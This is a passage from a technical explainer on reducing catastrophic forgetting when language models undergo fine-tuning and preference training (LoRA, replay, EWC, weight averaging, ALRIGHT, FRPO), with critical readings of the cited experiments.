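- **Code, SFT.** The rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less.
- **Code, continued pretraining.** Full fine-tuning seemed to forget more at any given HumanEval score, although LoRA needed more training to reach that score. The highest scores were out of LoRA's reach.
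- **Maths, continued pretraining.** The two methods made about the same trade-off at first. From 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning reached much higher scores without forgetting more.
- **Maths, SFT.** Full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off.

LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning while learning the same amount, but in these experiments it did so only for code. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. If so, training on maths changes the model less, which leaves less forgetting for LoRA to prevent.

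Even for SFT on code, where the results are clearest, LoRA did not match full fine-tuning on every measure. The two tied on the share of single attempts that solved a problem. But full fine-tuning did better in a more sensitive test, which used more varied sampling and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. That advantage lasted until the number of attempts reached 64.

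The training settings also complicate the comparison. Biderman and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate, apparently to maximize its score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues later found that SFT with gentler settings can learn equally well and forget far less, so full fine-tuning might have done better on the old tests with other settings.

The effect of rank is also hard to interpret because $\alpha$ was always twice the rank. With a fixed $\alpha$, the factor $\alpha/r$ would average over the adapter's rank-1 terms, but here it was 2 at every rank. At the same learning rate, the first update of a rank-256 adapter would therefore be about 16 times as large as that of a rank-16 adapter. Some of the extra forgetting at high rank may come from larger updates rather than from the number of directions.

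### Comparisons with weight decay and dropout

Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA with two older methods for reducing overfitting. They fully fine-tuned the model on the code examples with either *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, or *dropout* in the attention layers, which randomly switches off parts of the computation. Both versions learned and forgot about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning, while the rank-256 LoRA adapter learned as much and forgot less.

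Neither method is designed to keep a model near its starting point, which makes this result less surprising. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their values before fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use a penalty on the distance from the original weights, or a lower learning rate.

LoRA also preserved more variety than full fine-tuning. When each model wrote 50 programs per HumanEval problem, the base model produced the most distinct programs, the fully fine-tuned model produced the fewest, and the LoRA model was in between. This is a crude measure, since two programs count as different even if they differ only in a variable name.

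Another of their experiments is more relevant to preference training, which usually follows SFT on a broad mixture of tasks. When models were trained on Tülu-v2-mix, which includes conversations, summaries, code and maths, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, maths and general knowledge, even at lower ranks. It had also forgotten less after six passes through the data. However, this experiment used example answers rather than the comparisons used in preference training.

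### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank update can be more disruptive than a full-rank update of the same overall size because it concentrates the change in a few directions. Suppose full fine-tuning produces an update with a Frobenius norm of 0.64, spread evenly over 4,096 directions. Each singular value is then 0.01. If a rank-16 adapter's update has the same norm, spread evenly over its 16 directions, each singular value is 0.16.

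If one of these directions grows enough, it becomes one of the strongest singular directions of the combined matrix, even though it resembles none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call this an *intruder dimension* in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*. Researchers find intruder dimensions by comparing the strongest singular directions after training with all the original ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all the original ones has a cosine similarity of 0.016 with each.

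Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often, but not always, causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, according to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Some training settings produce strong new directions unlike those in the original weights, and these cause the additional forgetting.

Biderman and colleagues found a different pattern after full fine-tuning on code. The singular values of the trained matrix were distributed much like those of the original, and the update was spread over a very large number of directions. Two models with the same score on a new task can therefore have changed in different ways. A developer who uses LoRA still has to test the model's old abilities, especially after raising the learning rate or $\alpha$.

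### Evidence from PPO

Sun and colleagues provide direct evidence from preference training. They used PPO to train a LoRA adapter for LLaMA 7B, which roughly matched a published, fully fine-tuned model. Removing the KL penalty did not lower the adapter's win rate, which was 48.2% without the penalty and 47.5% with it. They suggest that LoRA may itself keep the policy close to the reference model, because it leaves most weights unchanged.

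Their measurements are evidence against a strong version of this idea. Without a penalty, the adapter did not hold the policy in place. By step 180, the KL divergence was about six times as large as with the standard penalty, although the judges rated the answers no lower. Across all their runs, win rates were highest at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 per token, or 10 to 24 for a 200-token answer, and declined above that range.

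Sun and colleagues also checked whether PPO made the models less accurate. They asked the models for biographies of 183 people, split each answer into individual claims and measured the share that were correct.

| Model | Tokens per answer | Facts per answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before PPO | 121 | 19.3 | 39.7% |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 248 | 37.1 | 34.5% |
| PPO, LoRA with KL penalty | 171 | 26.7 | 39.4% |
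| PPO, LoRA without KL penalty | 218 | 33.9 | 38.4% |

Precision fell by 5.2 points with full fine-tuning and by only 0.3 points with LoRA and a KL penalty. The smaller drop may not mean less forgetting, because the fully fine-tuned model also wrote answers twice as long as the SFT model's. Multiplying precision by the number of facts per answer gives roughly 13 correct facts after full fine-tuning, compared with 8 before PPO. Wrong facts rose from roughly 12 to 24. Precision may have fallen without any forgetting, because the longer answers included details the model had never learned.

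The LoRA model without a KL penalty is a better comparison, because it gave almost as many facts as the fully fine-tuned model and got more of them right. LoRA may therefore have had some protective effect. But the fully fine-tuned model came from another group's shorter training run, so this comparison is as uneven as the win-rate comparison. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their explanation would require full fine-tuning without the KL penalty.

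### Rank and drift in GRPO

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ran this kind of experiment with GRPO and rewards for maths problems. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters for 300 steps, with adapter ranks from 4 to 128. In all three families, the KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank. It was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

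For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, they also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning:

| Training | Final reward with KL penalty | Final reward without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | just below 4.0 | just below 4.0 |

KL divergence stayed about ten times smaller in the LoRA runs than in the full fine-tuning runs. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affected KL divergence more than the penalty did. LoRA also earned the higher reward, so learning less does not by itself explain its lower divergence here.

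However, the learning rate alone could explain both the large drift and the collapse to zero reward in full fine-tuning. Rottman and colleagues used the same rate in all runs, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a rate that suits an adapter may be far too high for training all the weights. A fair test would tune the rate for each method and then compare KL at equal reward.

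Higher-rank adapters may also have drifted further because they learned more. In the Gemma runs without a KL penalty, GSM8K accuracy rose steadily from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. The other models showed no clear increase in accuracy with rank, and each result comes from a single run.

Rottman and colleagues support their explanation with a proof for a network with one layer. They show that the KL divergence is at most $x e^x$, apart from a small error term, where

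$$x = C\,(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k})^2$$

Here $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix, and $C$ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, going from rank 16 to rank 128 increases $x$ by only 23%, which is far too little to explain a tenfold increase in drift unless $x$ is already large. The proof also assumes that both adapter matrices start with random numbers, although one of them normally starts at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the proof as intuition for how rank can matter, not as a prediction for real models.

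Their experiments measured drift rather than forgetting. The results tables give no scores for the untrained models, so they can't show whether any ability declined. If the relation between KL and forgetting in *RL's Razor* holds for adapters, a lower rank should reduce forgetting. But the same relation implies that a lower learning rate or stopping earlier could do so too.

### What this means for DPO

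None of these comparisons used DPO, and there is reason to doubt that LoRA prevents DPO's most distinctive failure, a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues show that when the two answers are one token each, a DPO step moves the model's internal vector for the text along a single line, from the rejected token towards the chosen one. Even a rank-1 adapter can move a vector along a line, so limiting the rank doesn't rule out this fall in probability, though a small adapter might still reduce side effects on other prompts.

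The source of the training answers may matter more than the LoRA rank, since another model's answers are unfamiliar text whether training updates an adapter or all the weights. To test whether LoRA helps in a particular case, the developer can train one copy of the model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning to the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, then compare their forward KL and scores on older tests.

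### Adapters designed to forget less

Low rank alone doesn't protect old abilities, so three recent methods add explicit protection to LoRA, each by restricting a different property of the update.

**SCLoRA**, by Wi and Park, limits how much the adapter can change the weights. It writes the adapter as an SVD, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and trains the three parts separately. After each step, it reduces any singular value above a set limit to that limit. It bases the limit on the distribution of singular values in the original matrix. A penalty also keeps the directions within each of $U$ and $V$ perpendicular, so that several can't combine into one large change.

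The cap may not be the main reason SCLoRA works. In the film-review experiment, RoBERTa's accuracy on its original task was 32.4% with plain LoRA, 49.7% with perpendicular directions but no cap, and 51.3% with full SCLoRA. In the sentence-comparison experiment, however, removing the cap lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 17.6%.

**OPLoRA** restricts the directions of the update. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, assume that a matrix's strongest singular directions hold its most important knowledge. They remove from the update everything that responds to the top $k$ input directions or pushes the output along the top $k$ output directions:

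$$\Delta W = (I - U_k U_k^\top)\, BA\, (I - V_k V_k^\top)$$

The matrices $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain those directions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Xiong and Xie prove that the update leaves the layer's output unchanged for inputs along the protected directions. But the formula doesn't limit the size of the update, so a strong new direction outside the protected set could still outrank the original ones. OPLoRA therefore doesn't rule out intruder dimensions.

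**LaLoRA**, by Sliwa and colleagues, takes sensitivity into account. Before training, it estimates how much each adapter weight $\theta_i$ affects performance on old tasks, using the squared gradient on a few examples. This gives an importance $h_i$ for each weight, and the training loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,0})^2$$

where $\theta_{i,0}$ is the weight's starting value. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss if its importance is 100, but only 0.01 if its importance is 1. The estimate has a gap. Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero at that point, so the formula gives every weight in $A$ an importance of zero and protects only those in $B$.

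The table compares each method with plain LoRA in one experiment. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

| Method | Model and new task | New task, LoRA → method | Old ability, LoRA → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLoRA | LLaMA 2 7B, common sense | 77.6% → 81.0% | Perplexity on books: 11.4 → 8.3 (6.6 before training) |
| OPLoRA, $k = 128$ | LLaMA 2 7B, maths | 44.9% → 49.4% | Average of three reasoning tests: 49.6% → 51.7% |
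| LaLoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 24.8% → 24.0% | Average of three reasoning tests: 60.9% → 64.9% |

The most informative control comes from Sliwa and colleagues, who compared LaLoRA with a penalty that treats all adapter weights alike. At its most protective setting, the uniform penalty kept the score on old tests at 65.7%, but accuracy on the new maths problems fell to 18.4%. LaLoRA kept nearly as much of the old ability while losing much less accuracy on the new problems, which suggests that knowing which weights matter helps. With milder settings, the two penalties performed almost equally.

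LaLoRA had an advantage because its importance estimates came from the same three benchmarks used to measure forgetting. But estimates from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on the other two benchmarks. A developer therefore needs examples of only some of the old abilities.

OPLoRA's gains are harder to judge. In the maths experiment, most of the improvement came from one test of easy science questions, where the score rose from 62.2% to 67.3%. In most of the other comparisons with plain LoRA, the gains were below two points. After training on common-sense questions, the version with $k = 16$ had exactly the same three scores on old tasks as plain LoRA, which could be a copying error in the paper. Xiong and Xie also give no scores for the untrained models, so it isn't clear how much plain LoRA had forgotten. Training took 6 hours and 12 minutes with OPLoRA and 5 hours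 and 13 minutes with plain LoRA.

All three methods add protection against forgetting during SFT. They could in principle be combined with PPO or DPO, since they change the adapter or add a term to the loss, but these experiments don't show how well that would work. Preference training already uses a reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts, so the additional benefit might be smaller.

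### QLoRA's own effect

These experiments compare LoRA with full fine-tuning or with other adapters. None compares the same adapter on a 4-bit and a 16-bit base model, so they do not isolate QLoRA's effect on forgetting.

Results on how well QLoRA learns are mixed. Dettmers and colleagues found that it matched 16-bit training on a general knowledge test. Biderman and colleagues cite a later comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2023) that found QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If QLoRA learns less in some settings, it may also forget less there, but that would not be a special benefit of 4-bit storage.

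QLoRA can lower a model's scores both when it rounds the weights to 4 bits, before training, and when it trains the adapter. Only the loss from training counts as forgetting here. Suppose a model scores 64% on old tests at 16 bits and 63% after rounding. After training, the LoRA version scores 60% and the QLoRA version 59%, so both have lost four points through training. Comparing the QLoRA model with the original 16-bit model would give a loss of five points, but one of those comes from rounding.

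Rounding may have only a small effect. In the earlier example, it changed a weight by 0.0013. If every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix had a random error of about that size, the errors would mostly cancel out in any one direction, and their spectral norm would be only about 0.17. Wi and Park report spectral norms of 13 and 21 for plain LoRA adapters on two 7-billion-parameter models. This comparison is rough, because real rounding errors aren't perfectly random and every layer adds its own.

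A direct test needs scores for the 16-bit and 4-bit models both before and after training with identical adapters and data. The adapters should also reach the same score on the new task.

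## Replay, penalties and weight averaging

An adapter limits how training can change the weights, but it isn't designed to preserve any particular ability. Other methods have more specific targets. Replay mixes old data into the new training data. Penalties pull either the weights or the model's outputs back towards their old values. Weight averaging leaves training unchanged and averages the weights of the old and new models afterwards. Developers can use these methods with full fine-tuning or with adapters.

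### Replay in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used replay to repair the losses in reading and translation that plain PPO had caused. Their version, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the reward and the KL penalty in PPO's objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The new term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to texts $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. For each minibatch, the software added the PPO gradient to a pretraining gradient multiplied by $\gamma = 27.8$. The run used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy sampled.

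The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained a few solved examples. The reading scores measure overlap with the correct answer, the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation, and the HellaSwag score is a percentage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
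| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and HellaSwag, but only part of it on DROP and translation. Without solved examples in the prompt, however, it still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD (59.9 against 64.3). Raters liked its answers about as much as plain PPO's.

The PPO models started from a different SFT model than the one in the SFT column, so the difference between the two columns isn't exactly the effect of PPO. Their starting model had made two passes through the example answers, compared with 16 for the model in the SFT column, and 10% of its training data was pretraining text. The largest model lost the most on all four tests under plain PPO, whereas Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually lose less. There was only one model per size, so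 the largest model's result may be due to chance.

Replay can bring back old faults along with old skills. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. Plain PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx reached only 29%. The gap was smaller at 175 billion parameters (75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx). Replay probably lowers the scores because web text repeats these misconceptions.

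Replay also doubled training time. With half as much pretraining data, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. Using four times the original amount seemed to improve human ratings further, but training took a few times longer. Replay also did not prevent forgetting permanently. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its reading scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

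### Penalties on the weights

The simplest weight penalty, the L2 penalty, adds $\lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{i,0})^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_{i,0}$ is the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning. It penalizes changes to all weights equally, even though some matter far more than others for old abilities.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each weight its own importance $F_i$:

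$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,0})^2$$

LaLoRA's penalty has the same form but covers only adapter weights. The formula comes from approximating the old task's loss near the old weights. If the model has learned the old task well, that loss is close to a minimum, so its slope is about zero. Small changes to the weights then raise the loss in proportion to their square, and the curvature determines how fast.

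The full curvature matrix of a 7-billion-parameter model has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. EWC keeps only one number per weight, usually the average squared gradient of the log-probability of outputs on old data. It therefore misses cases where two changes are harmless separately but harmful together. The approximation also gets worse as the weights move further from their old values.

The importances take as much memory as the model when stored at 16 bits each. So do the old weights, although a PPO or DPO run often already has them in memory as the reference model. EWC also requires examples of the abilities it should protect, which is difficult when the old task is everything a model learned in pretraining.

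### Penalties on the outputs

PPO's KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, but strengthening it did not fully restore the reading scores and sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without replay, using GPT-3 as the reference model and raising $\beta$ as high as 2.0, 100 times their usual value.

This is expected because the penalty covers only the training prompts, few of which resemble a reading test or a French sentence. Replay uses other text, so it can protect abilities that the prompts never exercise. The KL penalty is still necessary, because even with replay, human ratings were poor at a $\beta$ of 0 and of 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

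*Distillation* trains the new model to reproduce the old model's output probabilities. If the developer uses only the preference prompts, distillation, like the KL penalty, doesn't directly constrain the model's behavior on other prompts. But the old model can produce outputs for any prompt, so the developer can add French sentences or exam questions without the original training data. In a simpler version, the old model generates answers to such prompts, and the developer mixes them into training as ordinary examples. This is replay with self-generated data, and it also copies the old model's mistakes.

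### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging takes place after training. It computes

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - c)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + c\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

for every weight, where $c$ is the new model's share. If a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.60 in training, $c = 0.5$ gives 0.55. The result is a single model of the original size, and trying another value of $c$ requires no training.

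With a LoRA adapter, the old weights are $W$ and the new ones are $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, so an average that gives the new weights a share $c$ is $W + c\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Averaging is therefore the same as reducing the adapter's scale.

A simple calculation shows how averaging the old and new weights can avoid much of the damage to old abilities while keeping most of the gain in reward. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the distance from the old weights, and the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the distance from the new ones. Halfway between the two, at $c = 0.5$, the model has 25% of the damage and 75% of the gain. At $c = 0.8$, it has 64% of the damage and 96% of the gain.

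In real models, however, some blends of the weights may work for neither purpose, especially after long training has moved the two models far apart. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging did not reliably reduce forgetting in the models they tested.

### Lin and colleagues' comparison

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) published the broadest comparison of these remedies in preference training, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public, on example conversations. They then trained it to be helpful and harmless, mainly with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and they trained the model on those answers.

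As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose, then fell. The model forgot even though on-policy training, in which it learns from its own recent answers, usually causes less forgetting than SFT on a teacher's answers.

To test most of the remedies, Lin and colleagues stored the best answers from a complete run and trained the starting model on them again, adding one remedy at a time. These tests are therefore closer to SFT on stored answers than to PPO. The remedies were:

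- stopping early
- a penalty on the weights' distance from their old values, either absolute (L1) or squared (L2)
- LoRA
- distillation
- weight averaging, both the simple version above and one that averages during training

All of these remedies reduced the alignment tax, but they also lowered the reward. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of each one and compared the trade-offs between reward and old abilities. Simple weight averaging did better than nearly all the others, including LoRA. LoRA needed rank 512, the highest they tried, to reach a reasonable reward when it adapted only the feed-forward matrices, but rank 16 was enough when it also adapted the attention matrices.

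A separate experiment tested the KL penalty in PPO, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger values partly reduced forgetting, but weight averaging again gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. With $\beta$ below 0.05, training collapsed before it reached its best reward.

### Why replay fell short

Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing the 400 million tokens of alignment data with up to four times as much pretraining text. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

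They suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. Four times the alignment data is 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. (The paper gives lower figures of 0.03% and 0.01%.) If only a tiny part of the original data was parallel French and English text, a random sample would contain little of it. Similarly, replay fully restored one of InstructGPT's reading scores but not its translation score.

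This doesn't show that replay is always worse than averaging. Lin and colleagues controlled the strength of replay only through the amount of old text, whereas Ouyang and colleagues also multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and found that the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed a factor of at least 20. A developer who knows which abilities matter could also choose the replayed text to match, for example by replaying translations instead of random web pages to preserve translation ability.

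### Why averaging might work

Forgetting must depend on more than how far the weights moved, because averaging beat an L2 penalty. The penalty finds the highest reward for a given distance, so no method could beat it if forgetting depended only on distance.

Lin and colleagues propose that the old and new models rely on partly different features, and that the averaged model can use both sets. For example, one classifier might recognise dogs by shape and another by fur texture. A combined classifier is less likely to fail, because shape and texture would both have to be misleading at once. They prove for a simplified classifier that averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar and when the two models use different features.

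They therefore predicted that averaging would help most in a network's first layers, which compute basic features, such as representations of words, that a translation and a polite answer both need. To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on old tasks, so there was no trade-off over at least some range. The pattern also appeared after DPO and PPO. These results support their account, although the proof covers a far simpler model than a 26-layer transformer.

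Heterogeneous model averaging, the layer-wise method, gives each of the model's three parts its own averaging weight $c$ while keeping the mean of the three fixed. It searches for the values that make about 2,000 high-scoring answers from the newly trained model most probable under the averaged model. It needs no data from old tasks. Three parts worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more adjustable values let the averaged model overfit the reward.

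Lin and colleagues also applied the method to two public 7-billion-parameter models, including Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% → 9.3% | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

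Every score rose, but none by more than 1.5 points. The table has no scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax the method recovered.

Their recommended ratio of 0.2 is also puzzling. They report that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment, but by their formula, 0.2 is the new model's share, so the blend would be 80% old model. In the simple model above, such a blend keeps only 36% of the reward gain. Real models may keep more, or the ratio may refer to the old model's share in some experiments. Each test takes little compute, so it is worth trying the whole range of ratios.

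### Training on examples and preferences together

Preference training can also make the model forget what it learned in SFT. The DPO loss has no term for the SFT examples, and it compares the policy with the SFT model only on the answers in the preference pairs. If the SFT examples taught the model to write SQL queries and the pairs contain only casual conversation, nothing in preference training protects that skill.

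A model with one weight, $\theta$, shows the problem. Suppose the SFT loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$ and the DPO loss is $(\theta - 3)^2$. If SFT comes first and DPO second, training ends at $\theta = 3$, where the DPO loss is 0 and the SFT loss is 4. Training on the sum of both losses ends at $\theta = 2$, where each loss is 1.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove a more general version for a simplified language model with fixed features. For some datasets, training in sequence stays a fixed distance from the best possible trade-off, however long each stage lasts. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, as when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model. It doesn't show that such datasets are common. In a small example with two losses, training in sequence missed the weights that were good for both.

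Adding the two losses together would solve this, but computing both at every step takes much more memory. Fernando and colleagues alternate instead. In their method ALRIGHT, the software makes a random choice before each step. With probability $p$, it takes a DPO step on a preference pair, and otherwise it takes an SFT step on an example answer. On average, this minimises

$$p\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-p)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

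at about the cost of ordinary training. A second version, MAXRIGHT, decides between the two losses adaptively during training.

With Llama 3 8B, the methods beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU and by up to 31% in win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. They require the SFT and preference datasets at the same time. A company that trains its own model from the base version has both, but someone who downloads a finished chat model usually doesn't have its SFT data.

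### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

All these remedies depend on whoever does the later training. A developer who releases a model can't make its users replay data or add penalties. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the earlier training, so that what it teaches survives ordinary fine-tuning later.

Their method, *fine-tuning robust policy optimisation* (FRPO), assumes that later training may change the policy in the worst possible way within a certain KL divergence. It then looks for the policy whose reward would be highest even after such a change. This leads to the objective

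$$\max_{\pi}\; -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the worst answers. When $\lambda$ is very large, the first term becomes the average reward, and the method reduces to GRPO.

Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 0.8, while policy B earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. B has the higher average, 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.2$, the first term is 0.8 for A and 0.45 for B. Later training could easily make B's bad answers more common, whereas A has none to amplify.

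Sabbaghi and colleagues used FRPO and GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two methods gave similar results at this stage. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, such as general instructions or grade-school maths. After this, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. The Mistral model's maths score after fine-tuning was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so FRPO didn't preserve refusals simply by making the model learn less. FRPO also preserved safety better across 48 combinations of data, learning rate, training length and adapter settings.

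Sabbaghi and colleagues report the clearest numbers, from a test without safety data. They trained a Qwen maths model on competition problems, which raised its accuracy from 56.6% to about 73%. They then trained it on 25,000 code examples with a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

| Maths training | Maths before code | Maths after code | Code after code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
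| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

After code training, the GRPO model was worse at maths than before its maths training, even though the code training changed only a small LoRA adapter. The researchers used LoRA here because full fine-tuning also caused a substantial drop. With $\lambda = 2$, FRPO prevented most of the loss in maths without reducing coding performance.

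The best $\lambda$ depends on the spread of the rewards. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for it, the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the KL divergence that later training may cause. In the safety experiments, the standard deviation was about 0.07. For $\rho$ between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, the rule gives a $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35, and 0.2 worked best. Rewards in the maths experiment varied about ten times as much, so the best $\lambda$ was ten times as large.

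Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work after small changes to them, preserved safety better than plain GRPO but less well than FRPO. This is further evidence that changes in outputs are a better guide to forgetting than changes in weights.

FRPO protects only the behaviour that its reward measures, so a model it has made robust in refusing harmful requests may still forget French. The derivation also assumes that later training stays within the KL limit on the earlier training prompts, but a determined attacker could ignore that limit. Because FRPO is a version of GRPO, it needs sampled answers and a reward, so it can't directly replace offline DPO.

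### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Old data | Extra memory | Extra training | What to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | pretraining text or earlier examples | little | substantial; twice the time for InstructGPT | amount and weight of old data |
| L2 penalty | none | old weights | almost none | strength |
| EWC | a sample for each ability | old weights and one importance per weight | one pass over the sample | strength |
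| Stronger KL penalty | none | none beyond the reference model | none | $\beta$ |
| Distillation | prompts, but no answers | old model | running the old model | strength and choice of prompts |
| Weight averaging | none | none during training | none | new model's share |
| Alternating SFT and DPO | the SFT examples | little | little | frequency of each step |
| FRPO | none | none beyond GRPO | none beyond GRPO | $\lambda$ |

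A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded chat model without its training data can try weight averaging first, because it needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. If one ability still suffers, the developer can have the old model answer prompts that exercise it, then add those prompts and answers to the next run. The developer can also combine the two methods by averaging the old weights with those of a model trained with replay. The developer should choose $c$ using scores on held-out preference pairs and tests of old abilities. The final check should use a separate set of questions, because trying many blends on the same test will favour one that did well by luck.

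## Updating a model repeatedly on new feedback

Most experiments on forgetting train a model once or twice and then test what it has lost. But a developer with a deployed model receives new feedback all the time and may train the model again every few weeks. Each round can damage the preferences it learned in earlier rounds as well as the abilities it learned in pretraining.

A model may do worse on old preference pairs after a new round of training because it has forgotten what the earlier round taught, or because the new feedback conflicts with the old. For example, if the first round rewarded detailed answers and the second rewards brief ones, a model that becomes terse has learned what its developer asked for. Replay can repair forgetting, but if the feedback conflicts, someone has to decide which preference the model should follow.

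### Choices for each round

A developer can retrain the original model on all the feedback so far or train the current model on the new feedback alone. Full retraining treats old and new feedback alike, but it takes more compute each round. If every round brings the same amount of feedback, ten rounds of full retraining process 55 rounds' worth of data, compared with 10 for training only on new feedback. Adding a replayed 5% of each earlier round to the new feedback brings the total to about 12. Full retraining and replay both need the old feedback, which privacy rules may require the developer to delete.

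With LoRA, there is also a choice about the adapter:

- **Continue the same adapter.** Its size stays constant, and the total change to each matrix never exceeds the adapter's rank.
- **Merge it into the model and start another.** After ten rounds at rank 32, the combined change to a matrix can have a rank of up to 320. Undoing one round requires a saved copy of its adapter.
- **Keep a separate adapter for each round.** The software then has to select one for each request or add several together.

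*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of continual learning, concludes that separate modules isolate old knowledge best and can bring forgetting close to zero. But storage grows, answers take slightly longer, and training on one task helps less with others. Separate adapters suit feedback from one customer or one kind of task, because the software can tell which adapter a request needs. They suit general preferences less well. If every round's feedback should apply to every conversation, all the adapters have to be active together, and they can interfere with one another again.

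The remaining choice is whether to keep the same reference model in every round or replace it with the latest policy.

### Fixed and moving reference models

In the exact solution of the shared objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If each round's final policy becomes the next round's reference model, these factors accumulate:

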